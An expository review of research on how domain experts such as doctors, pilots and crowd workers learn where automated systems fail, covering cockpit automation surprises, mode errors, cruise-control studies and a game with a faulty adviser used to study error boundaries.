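# How domain experts learn where an automated system fails

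## What a mental model of an automated system is

A mental model of an automated system is a person's internal picture of it, which they use to explain what it does and predict what it will do. For example, a doctor may be about to discharge a patient with heart failure. A computer program estimates from the patient's record whether the patient will be back in the hospital within 30 days, and recommends for or against special outpatient care, which is expensive. The doctor makes the final decision for each patient, either accepting the recommendation or overriding it.

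Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a case like this one to set out what the doctor needs to know. The doctor can go wrong by accepting a mistaken recommendation, which is called overreliance, or by overriding a correct one. Programs of this sort exist. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, links hospitals' payments to their readmission rates, so hospitals have a reason to want forecasts. Bayati, Braverman and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, built a predictive model for heart failure patients and noted that forecasts for individual patients were not widely used, partly because of their limited accuracy.

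The doctor may have to wait 30 days to find out whether the recommendation was right, and medical judgment is not a reliable substitute for knowing. In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, researchers asked attending physicians, residents (doctors in training) and nurses to estimate the chance of readmission for 359 patients leaving a general medicine service. They compared these estimates with the LACE index, which adds up points for length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, the attendings scored 0.689, the residents 0.641, the nurses 0.628 and the index 0.620. A doctor who overrides the index whenever it looks wrong is therefore replacing a weak forecast with one that is only slightly better. To do better than both the index and unaided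 judgment, the doctor has to know which patients the index tends to get wrong.

The doctor is a domain expert, meaning someone skilled in the task that the system performs or assists, who need not know how its makers built it. Pilots, radiologists and programmers are often in the same position. Much of what they believe about a system comes from ordinary use, but they can also learn about it more deliberately. In a learning phase, a person works through cases with the system to learn its behavior, before or apart from ordinary use. A debrief is a structured discussion or set of questions, after the system has acted, about what happened, why, and what to conclude. For instance, a hospital might have its doctors work through fifty old cases with known outcomes before putting the system into use, then meet monthly to review the cases it got wrong.

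### How it works, what it will output, when it will be wrong

Someone who understands the readmission program may know how it works, what it will output for a given patient, or when that output will be wrong. They can know any one of these without knowing the other two.

An engineer can know how a system works without being able to predict what it will do. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* describes NYUTron, a 2023 language model that predicts readmission from a patient's discharge note. An engineer may be able to explain every step by which such a model turns text into a probability, but still be unable to tell from a new note whether the model will predict readmission, let alone whether that prediction will be right.

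A nurse on the ward might know only the program's outputs. After some months, the nurse has noticed that it flags nearly everyone who stays longer than a week, and can predict which patients it will flag. But the nurse has never seen the formula, and doesn't know which flags were mistaken because nobody reports back on which patients returned to the hospital.

A doctor who knows the method behind a simple score such as LACE can work out its output by hand, but still can't tell which scores are wrong. Patients who were readmitted had an average score of 11.3 and patients who were not had 10.1, so many scores must have been misleading, and the arithmetic doesn't show which ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found a similar gap between understanding a model and knowing its errors in experiments with 3,800 crowd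 workers. Some saw a model whose workings were visible, and others saw a black box that behaved identically. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at catching the model's large mistakes, which the paper tentatively attributes to information overload.

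A person can also know where a system fails without knowing how it works or what it will output. Bansal and colleagues had crowd workers play a game in which an artificial adviser named Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The rule for what counted as defective was random and hidden, so the workers could not learn the task. They also could not see how Marvin reached its verdicts, but they could learn where it failed. One worker eventually noticed that Marvin was wrong about small circles, whatever their color, and stopped accepting its verdicts on them. That worker could predict that Marvin's verdict on the next small circle would be unreliable, but not whether Marvin would call the circle defective or sound.

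A system's error boundary divides the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. In a program that flags patients, this is different from the division between flagged and unflagged patients, since both groups include correct and mistaken recommendations. Bansal and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a program that errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor's mental model includes a guess at this boundary, perhaps "it is bad with old people". A doctor who believed that would override many correct recommendations for older patients and accept some wrong ones for younger patients.

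To decide whether to accept or override a program's output, an expert needs to know the program's error boundary. Knowing how the program works is useful when it helps the expert locate that boundary. A doctor who learns that the record doesn't show whether patients take their medication can infer that the program will be too optimistic about a patient who skips it. Knowing how many layers the neural network has would not help the doctor predict such errors.

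### From small-scale models to calculators

Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, trace the idea of a mental model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described thinking as the use of "small-scale models" of reality. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of how people understand language and draw inferences. Schulz, in *From Mental Models*, associates Craik's version with symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1980s, in which researchers regarded both minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols.

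In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Donald Norman found that people's mental models of the machines they use are messy. He watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while thinking aloud. They were reasonably experienced, and most had used several types of calculator. All of them cleared the calculator before starting a new problem, often pressing the button several times, although only one of the three types needed clearing. One person explained that a press sometimes does not register. Another refused to use the memory for fear of wiping it by accident.

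Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and that people have trouble "running" them to work out what a machine will do. People also forget details they don't use, confuse similar devices, and keep up habits they know to be unnecessary, which he called "superstitious". He did not think these habits foolish. Pressing CLEAR three times on a calculator, for example, takes almost no effort, works on every model, and spares the user from remembering which machine needs what. In his account, a mental model need not be accurate as long as it is functional.

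That defense is harder to apply to the readmission program. A doctor who once saw it fail badly on a dialysis patient may override it for every dialysis patient afterwards. Like the extra button presses, this rule is simple and feels safe, but each unnecessary override discards a correct forecast, and the doctor may never find out.

### The phaser bank experiment

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether people need to know how a machine works in order to use it well. This was an open question at the time. Understanding ought to help, but almost everybody can use a telephone and very few people know how the telephone system works.

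Kieras and Bovair paid 40 people, recruited through campus advertising, to learn a computer-controlled panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights. The goal was to make one light flash. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a short text that presented the panel as the control for a "phaser bank" on the starship from *Star Trek*. Power ran from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and a knob selected which accumulator fed the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the material, which took them 19 minutes on average. Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took two tests immediately afterwards and a third about a week later.

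The group with the diagram took 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over the three tests, the diagram group used a correct procedure 80 percent of the time and the rote group 67 percent. The groups differed most in their use of shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had made four of the procedures needlessly long, and a week later the diagram group took a shorter route in 48 percent of the trials that allowed one, compared with 16 percent for the rote group. Learning the diagram took 1,141 seconds, which was more than the time it saved in training (about 760 seconds).

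A second study, in which participants had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud, suggested the reason. Participants with the diagram reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time, while those without it reached similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with much more effort. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a system works helps when a user can infer the operating steps from that knowledge, which can be quite superficial. Kieras later noted in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the starship story did not matter.

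The results for malfunctions were less favorable to the diagram. When the phaser bank itself had failed, an indicator showed that the main accumulator was fine, so trying the second one was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week after training, 21 percent of the rote group and 11 percent of the diagram group handled this case correctly. The diagram group was also more likely to conclude that the device was unusable without pressing the firing button. This mistake made up 28 percent of its errors, compared with 5 percent of the rote group's. Participants who knew how the parts fit together sometimes relied on their own reasoning when they could have checked it by pressing one button.

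None of these participants was an expert in a field the device served, and the device was a fixed mechanism with a few parts, which one page could describe completely. Nobody can describe a neural network completely on one page. The same criterion still applies, however, so an explanation of a network is worth a doctor's time if the doctor can infer from it something about what to do.

### Why skill at the task is not knowledge of the machine

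In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, a conceptual paper that proposes hypotheses but does not test them, Holstein and Satzger (2025) point out that early decision-support programs ran on explicit rules. These rules essentially restated what the field already knew, so a doctor who knew medicine could follow the program's logic. Neural networks learn patterns from data, and their logic is opaque even to a specialist in the subject. Holstein and Satzger argue that experts therefore now need more than domain knowledge. They also need a picture of how the system processes information and a sense of where each outperforms the other.

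Part of the difficulty is that the expert and the program work from different facts. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed pills, while the program has the latest test results and their trend. Bansal and colleagues point out that this difference can make the program's errors look random to the doctor. Two patients may look alike to the doctor but differ in a measurement that only the program uses, and the program may be right about one and wrong about the other. More years of medical practice will not make such errors look less random.

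Expertise can also make people confidently wrong. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files they want to keep out of version control, the shared record of a project's code. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, describe a user who believes that a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a project's files, cannot read the files on that list. The user may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company. A novice who had never heard of .gitignore would not make this mistake.

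People are poor judges of gaps in their own understanding. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something, and on the arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified picture from correction. Experts seem likely to have especially many such arguments, though the review does not test this. When the program misses a patient, a cardiologist can find a cardiological reason that may have nothing to do with how the program works.

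Skill at the task still matters because it determines how much the system can add to a person's own judgment. In the comparison of clinicians with the LACE index, the index added predictive value only to the residents' forecasts. The score has the same error boundary for a resident and an attending, but the resident has more to gain from knowing where it is right.

### A term with several meanings

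Researchers who study mental models do not agree on what they are looking for. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 empirical studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI systems, and describes the use of the term as "conceptually fragmented". Some of the studies evaluated what people understand about one system, while others examined lay theories about a whole class of systems, which is closer to asking what people think AI is.

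The studies also rest on different assumptions about what a mental model contains. Researchers traditionally distinguish functional models, about how a system behaves, from structural models, about how it works inside. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that this distinction no longer covers the field, because some studies look for analogies and others for the human qualities people attribute to a system. The type of system and the habits of the research community usually influence the choice of method more than theory does, particularly in work on predictive AI and on self-driving or driver-assist vehicles. According to the workshop proposal, researchers often use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory" and "sensemaking".

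Some of this looseness is hard to avoid because nobody can observe a mental model directly. Norman distinguished the user's model of a machine from the researcher's model of the user's model, and only the latter appears in print. The looseness causes practical problems when two studies both report that an intervention improved people's mental models, but one scored descriptions of the system's inner workings and the other scored predictions of its mistakes. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a system's workings made it harder for people to catch its large mistakes, which is a reason not to treat one measure as a substitute for the other.

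## Why long experience leaves gaps: pilots and cockpit automation

An airline pilot can fly with the same automated system for thousands of hours and still not know what it will do in some situations. Pilots learn only the functions they use and the failures they encounter, so rare functions and failures stay unknown to them.

If a situation comes up once in 10,000 flights, a pilot who makes 5,000 flights in a career has about a 61 percent chance of never meeting it. Pilots also limit their own experience of the automation. If one way of changing altitude works, they have little reason to try the others, and if they avoid a confusing function, they don't find out what it does.

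Much of the evidence concerns the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner along a planned route from takeoff to landing. It became common with the "glass cockpit" of the 1980s, in which screens replaced dials. Pilots can program a whole route on a keypad, or use knobs on a separate panel to set a heading, speed or altitude directly. The system has many modes, settings that determine what it controls and how. Some modes switch without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or its speed becomes unsafe.

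In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener observed that high-technology cockpits required less physical work but more planning and monitoring, and created opportunities for new and more serious errors. He also noted that the equipment was highly reliable. This reliability gives pilots few failures to learn from.

### What pilots said they did not understand

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews who flew the Boeing 757 at two US airlines. Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent that there were still modes and features they did not understand.

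In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) report a survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Only 135 of the 887 pilots surveyed replied, so pilots with complaints may be overrepresented. Two-thirds of those who replied said the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft reported fewer problems, but at least a third of them still reported surprises and at least a quarter still reported features they did not understand.

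Sarter and Woods also asked for specific incidents. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the aircraft should have started its descent, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots worked out why and started the descent, the aircraft was far above its planned path. The computer then flew it down at 6,000 feet per minute to return to that path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

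Other pilots mentioned functions that they hardly ever used, did not understand, and did not consider critical. They may be right, but it is hard to judge the importance of a function without understanding it.

In the mid-1990s, Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses studied whether pilots at Continental Airlines learned more as they kept flying, which a single survey cannot show. In a study reprinted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999), they surveyed pilots who were moving to the 757, most of them new to glass cockpits. A few months after training, 35 of 83 pilots agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. About a year later, 20 of the same 83 agreed.

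So a year of ordinary flying helped some pilots, but not all. Seven of the 20 had not agreed the first time, perhaps because they had since run into something unfamiliar. Of 94 pilots, 91 said they now felt comfortable in the aircraft, and almost half had felt that way within two months of starting regular flights. Many evidently felt comfortable well before they understood the whole system, and some felt comfortable without understanding all of it.

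### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Questionnaires miss the gaps that pilots don't know they have. To find these gaps, Sarter and Woods built a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems that came up in their survey and in their observations of pilots in training. With a flight instructor, they chose tasks and events that would expose each problem. For example, to find out whether pilots understood how the system controls the engines during takeoff, they asked them how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots.

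Twenty airline pilots took part as paid volunteers. Fourteen had experience with glass cockpits, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew alone for about an hour in a training simulator, while the instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. When the workload was low, the researchers also asked about events they had no time to simulate. They asked during the flight to learn whether pilots could apply their knowledge in context as well as recite it.

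Most pilots handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of these tasks. The pilots did much worse on unusual events and on predicting what the automation would do next.

| Task | Pilots who answered fully |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with automatic engine control on | 4 of 20 |
| Predict the two main engine-control messages during takeoff | 5 of 20 |
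| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 |
| Explain the effect of losing the descent guidance signal below 1,500 feet | 15 percent |

One such gap could matter in an aborted takeoff. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles toward takeoff power. If the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described the procedure without mentioning disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realized what they had missed, and two were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case. Four gave the right answer, but one of them thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

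Leaving the approach mode was also difficult. Air traffic control may tell a pilot to turn away during the final descent to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot must then leave the mode quickly. Seven pilots did not know any way to do this. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. When the observer cut the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right display. The only sign was that some markings had disappeared.

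Experience made a large difference on only three tasks. All 14 experienced pilots could program a descent to avoid other traffic, but only one of the six trainees could. The experienced pilots were also better at predicting what the system does when the aircraft climbs too steeply, and at joining a particular course after takeoff. Selective exposure would produce this pattern, because pilots on regular flights get to practice descending around traffic but seldom have to abort a takeoff at 40 knots.

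Sarter and Woods picked events that had already caused trouble, so the scores show how pilots cope with known weak spots rather than how much of the whole system they understand. Some questions were hypothetical, and a pilot who forgets to mention a step might still perform it in the aircraft. Sarter and Woods doubted this for the throttles, because a pilot who does not expect them to move has no reason to hold them back.

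The pilots also seemed to overestimate their understanding. They had more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than the earlier surveys had suggested, particularly those with experience of glass cockpits. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The evidence for overconfidence is indirect because it comes from comparing survey answers in one study with simulator results in another. A plausible explanation is that pilots can get by with a few familiar methods and, when a situation becomes confusing, switch from the programmed route to the simpler knobs. They can then land safely without learning what they had misunderstood.

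### Mode error and automation surprise

A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is an example. A computer user usually notices the error at once, but a pilot may see little sign of it until much later.

Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by pointing its nose down. In this mode, any altitude limits the pilots programmed have no effect. Pilots could enter it deliberately by selecting a lower altitude and pulling a knob. They could also enter it without pulling the knob if they selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was already close to its previous target.

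In Sarter and Woods's account, the accident unfolded as follows:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude that the crew had set earlier. The system switched to a mode for leveling off at that altitude.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because of the mode the system was in, this put the aircraft into open descent.
3. The engines went to idle. Without power, the aircraft could keep its selected speed only by descending very fast.
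4. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact. With the engines at idle, they could not recover in time, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to its earlier target. A pilot who did not expect the mode to change would have had little reason to check the mode display. The fatal action, selecting a lower altitude, was routine and would usually have had an ordinary result, so a pilot could do it hundreds of times without learning about the exception.

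The crew's discovery in the last 10 seconds was an automation surprise. The Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation uses this term for a weakness in a pilot's mental model that leaves the pilot surprised when the aircraft does not behave as expected. In the bureau's survey of airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, which appears in the same Flight Safety Foundation publication, 61 percent of the 1,268 respondents agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise. About a quarter of the pilots who received the form replied. Most surprises are much milder than the one at Bangalore. For example, 15 percent of the respondents said that the system sometimes failed to level off at an altitude as they expected.

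These problems come from cockpit design as well as from gaps in pilots' knowledge. A designer could remove the hidden route into open descent, or make every mode change impossible to miss. The Bureau recommended that manufacturers consider announcing all mode changes with both a sound and a visual signal. Sarter and Woods blamed both poor displays and incomplete mental models, and said that each makes the other worse. If the display doesn't show clearly what the automation is doing, pilots have to rely on their mental model, and they get less of the feedback that would correct it.

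### Why automation takes away the practice it requires

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the system and takes over when it cannot handle a situation. But people keep up a skill by using it, and the operator no longer uses the skills needed to take over.

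The same applies to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they find out whether their understanding is right by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who only watches gets little practice or feedback, and professionals who hand their work to current AI systems can lose feedback in the same way. When the automation does fail, the situation is likely to be unusual, so the operator has to perform better than normal with less practice than before. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training, and that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most because they intervene least often.

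Woods called it a myth that investing in automation reduces the investment needed in human expertise, though airlines had hoped it would. AIN (2008), an aviation news service, quoted him years later.

On the first day of training at Continental, 43 of 102 pilots agreed that automation might cause them to lose their flying skills. A few months after training, 28 did. The drop shows that pilots had become less worried, but it doesn't show whether they had kept their skills, because the researchers did not measure how well anyone flew by hand.

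### What drivers learned about cruise control

Operators who rarely meet a system's limits could be told about them in advance. In a study published in 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested the effects of such descriptions using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and at a safe distance from the car in front. They selected 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three groups. One group read a realistic description that covered all the ways the system could fail, another read an idealized description that mentioned no failures, and the third read an incorrect description. The participants were ordinary drivers, not professionals, and the system was far simpler than the automation in an airliner.

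*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation* reports that even drivers who started with a wrong or incomplete picture of the system moved toward a realistic one as they gained experience. But the more they had to revise that picture, the less they trusted and accepted the system. An idealized description raised trust only at the start, and trust then fell steadily as drivers ran into limits the description had left out.

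This looks more encouraging than the results for pilots because experience did correct the drivers' mistakes, but it could do so only for limits they met. If the description leaves out a failure and it never happens, the driver has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A driver who did read about the failure may be better off at first, but could easily forget it without a reminder on the road.

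Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared drivers who used the system with drivers who did not. They found that users' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it had no effect. This suggests that telling drivers what the system cannot do would help more than telling them to be more wary.

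### Supplying the missing cases in a simulator

Airlines have simulators, which are a better tool than written descriptions. An instructor can stage a failure that a pilot might never meet in a career, and nobody gets hurt if the pilot handles it badly. Afterward, the two can discuss what happened, much as soldiers do in an after-action review.

Sarter and Woods watched 10 crews go through this kind of training for the 737-300. Each three-hour session covered a complete flight, with system failures in the later sessions. The instructor sometimes stopped the simulation to ask questions, and discussed the flight with the crew afterwards. These conversations showed whether pilots could explain what the automation was doing or were merely following "recipes". A pilot might correctly describe how the autothrottle behaves in a normal takeoff but be unable to work out what that meant for an aborted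 one. An instructor watching only normal takeoffs would miss this gap.

The discussions worked less well when the two pilots had different backgrounds. In six of the ten crews, one pilot had flown a glass cockpit before and the other had not. The newcomers sometimes kept questions to themselves because they felt they were slowing the training down.

The training also concentrated on standard operations. To pass the final four-hour check, pilots had to show that they could use the automation for tasks such as entering a flight plan, flying a holding pattern and setting up an approach. Pilots in the later experiment did well on such tasks. They had learned the cases that training covered, but had not learned most of the others from a year or more of regular flights.

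Sarter and Woods therefore recommended that training continue after pilots start regular flights, with chances to try rarely used functions and follow up on surprises they or their colleagues had met. Wiener, Chute and Moses suggested that airlines consider a one-day session during each pilot's first year to answer questions and practice little-used procedures, though they acknowledged it would be very expensive. Training also depends on the instructors, and the Australian Bureau found that many of them had never learned how to teach.

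Some weak evidence suggests that simulator training helps. Wiener, Chute and Moses quote a safety report from a captain who lost an engine after only a month on an Airbus. The captain landed without incident and credited the training and a very competent first officer. Continental's pilots also rated their training very highly. But one successful landing doesn't show what an untrained captain would have done, and pilots can rate a course highly even if it leaves out the cases they will need. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would put pilots through a rare event, train some of them on it, and bring everyone back months later to face it again without warning.

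Mitchell, Vermeulen and Naidoo (2009) compared surveys of pilots from 1991, 2001 and 2008. Some of the pilots' perceptions had changed, but several of the issues they raised about automated cockpits were the same after 17 years, even though glass cockpits had become normal by then.

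## Learning a system's errors from trial and feedback

Airline pilots seldom see their automation fail, and when it does something odd they may never find out why. Laboratory experiments can remove both obstacles to learning by using a system that errs often and telling people right after each decision whether it was correct. Even then, people learn some kinds of error quickly and others hardly at all.

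### The cycle of recommendation, decision and reward

Bansal and colleagues, who described the doctor with the readmission program, break this kind of work into a repeating cycle:

1. A case arrives, written as x. For the doctor, this is a patient about to go home.
2. The system recommends an action, h(x), which may be wrong.
3. The person accepts the recommendation or overrides it.
4. The person receives a reward. Its size depends on what they decided, on what the best action was, and on costs such as time.

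The total reward over many cycles measures how well the person and the system perform together. People learn about the system in the fourth step, but this works poorly for the doctor because the outcome comes late and is hard to interpret. If the doctor puts a patient in the outpatient program and the patient stays well, the doctor can't tell whether the warning was false or the extra care worked.

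In this notation, the error boundary is a function, f(x, h(x)), that takes a case x and the system's recommendation h(x) and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" otherwise. The person's mental model is another function, m(x′), which returns their guess about whether the recommendation is correct. The input is written x′ because the person and the system may have different information about the case. Overreliance occurs when m returns "true" and f returns "false", and a mistaken override occurs when m returns "false" and f returns "true".

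The simplest model is a yes-or-no guess about whether the system is right. Bansal and colleagues note that a richer model could give a probability and take account of what the system recommended and how confident it was. For example, a doctor might believe that the program is right nine times in ten when it calls a patient high-risk, but only six times in ten when it calls one low-risk.

### What makes errors easy or hard to learn

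Bansal and colleagues name two properties of an error boundary, and one of the task, that should affect how easily people learn it.

An error boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. Their hypothetical program that errs on two groups of patients needs a fairly long rule:

(age = old AND blood pressure = high) OR (age = young AND blood pressure = low)

This rule has two conditions joined by "or", each with two parts. If a program errs only on young patients with low blood pressure, one of those conditions describes all its errors, so its error boundary is more parsimonious.

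Stochasticity is the amount of randomness in the errors. If the program is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else, its error boundary is not stochastic. If it is wrong about only 90 percent of those patients, the boundary is somewhat stochastic, and a doctor who knows the rule will still sometimes be surprised. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons for this randomness. The program may use a simple pattern that fits most cases but gets a few near the edge wrong. It may rely on information the doctor does not have. Or the outcome may depend on things that nobody recorded.

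Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more rules to consider. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 two-feature rules such as "small and circular", and ten features allow 180. A patient's record contains far more than ten features.

### Twenty-five workers and a faulty adviser

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with their assembly-line game, which includes the adviser Marvin. For each version of the game, they hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. In every round, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The worker saw the result after each round.

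Bansal and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to exclude people who were not really trying, which left about 19 per version. Someone who tried hard but never worked out the rule would also have scored badly, so the results probably make learning look somewhat easier than it was.

On average, the remaining workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. The paper follows in detail the worker who came to distrust Marvin on small circles, the only objects on which Marvin erred. The worker could see three features of each object. After accepting a wrong verdict on a small red circle and losing 16 cents, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then accepted wrong verdicts on several small blue circles before learning to override those too. Later, the worker mistakenly accepted another verdict on a small red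 circle, and after that overrode Marvin on all small circles. Most of the mistakes came before about round 45.

The model "small red circles" was overfitted, meaning too narrow, because it included a color that happened to be present when Marvin failed. The opposite mistake is an overgeneralized model, such as "Marvin is wrong about small things", which would make the worker override correct verdicts on small squares. A doctor who sees the readmission program fail on an elderly man with kidney disease must likewise decide whether the cause was his age, his kidneys, the combination, or something else.

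In the game, a worker with an overfitted model loses 16 cents on each error they fail to expect, while a worker with an overgeneralized model gives up only 4 cents on each correct verdict they override. When errors are this expensive, it makes sense to start with a broad rule and narrow it later. But workers can narrow the rule only if they find out that some overrides were unnecessary. Workers in the game could see this, while a doctor who overrides a recommendation may never learn that it was correct.

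Workers scored higher when a single condition described Marvin's errors than when the rule had two conditions joined by "or". They generally scored lower when objects had more visible features. For a given number of features, workers did better when the single condition had more parts, such as "small red circles" instead of "circles", even though this made the rule less simple. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors were then more specific. A longer condition covers fewer objects, so a worker can safely accept more of Marvin's verdicts.

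### When accepting is worth it

The payoffs determine how reliable Marvin has to be before a worker should accept its verdict. If p is the chance that the verdict is correct, accepting earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

Accepting and overriding have the same expected payoff when Marvin is right 80 percent of the time on a given kind of object, so a worker should accept only when Marvin is right more often than that. In general, if a correct acceptance gains G and a wrong one loses L, both compared with overriding, the break-even point is L/(G + L). This is 50 percent when G and L are equal, and 99 percent when L is 99 times G.

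This also shows how much a worker can earn from a good mental model. If Marvin is right in 80 percent of rounds, a worker breaks even by accepting every verdict or by accepting none. A worker who knows exactly where the errors are and accepts only the correct verdicts earns an average of 3.2 cents a round.

Overriding the system is usually less attractive in real work than in the game, because no button supplies the right answer. The doctor has to compare the program's accuracy on a group of patients with the doctor's own accuracy on the same group.

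### Do random errors defeat learning?

Bansal and colleagues also varied how random Marvin's errors were. In three versions of the game, Marvin was always right outside a certain group of objects and wrong 100, 85 or 70 percent of the time inside it. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong 85 percent of the time inside the group and 15 percent of the time outside it.

The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time to 100 percent in the three one-sided versions but stayed close to 50 percent in the two-sided version. Bansal and colleagues conclude that workers found two-sided errors hard to learn and recommend that developers make a system's errors as predictable as possible.

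That conclusion matters a great deal for domain experts, because most real systems make some errors everywhere. But the payoffs offer another explanation. The table shows the average result of accepting a verdict in each version. The figures are calculated from the game's payoffs and error rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Errors outside the group | Errors inside the group | Accepting outside | Accepting inside |
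|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In the two-sided version, Marvin was right 85 percent of the time outside the group, just above the break-even point of 80 percent. Accepting its verdicts there earned an average of 1 cent a round, a quarter of what it earned in the other versions. It was also risky, because about one accepted verdict in seven was wrong and cost 16 cents, as much as four correct ones earned. A worker who understood the pattern perfectly might still have decided to press "compute" every time.

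The small gain would also have been hard to notice. The result of a single accepted verdict varies so much that a worker would need about 200 rounds outside the group to distinguish an average gain of 1 cent from luck (by two standard errors). The worker who learned about small circles needed only about 45 rounds in total.

The weak incentive may explain part of the result, though probably not all of it. Two-sided errors also make each piece of feedback less informative, because Marvin sometimes fails on objects it usually gets right and succeeds on objects it usually gets wrong. Lowering the penalty for a wrong acceptance from 16 cents to 4 would help separate the two explanations. Accepting would then earn 2.8 cents on average outside the group and lose 2.8 cents inside it, so workers would have an equally good reason to learn both sides. If they still chose no better than chance, the randomness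 of the errors would be the likely cause.

The payoffs also matter in the version with 70 percent errors. Marvin was right only 30 percent of the time inside the group, far below the break-even point, so workers were right to reject its verdicts there, including the ones that turned out to be correct. Bansal and colleagues instead take the workers' distrust as a sign that randomness makes trust difficult, noting that fewer than half trusted Marvin even though it was right more often in this version.

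Few researchers have followed up on these questions. Seven years after the experiments with Marvin, *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. The paper, on mental models and team performance, appeared in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

### Blood vessels in mouse brains

The workers in Marvin's game could not learn the task itself, so they had only Marvin's errors to think about. Domain experts also have to judge the case. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied 58 people who already knew the task, all players of the online game *Stall Catchers*. Volunteers in the game help Alzheimer's research by watching short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or has stalled. The players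 ranged from novice to expert, and the game requires no medical training.

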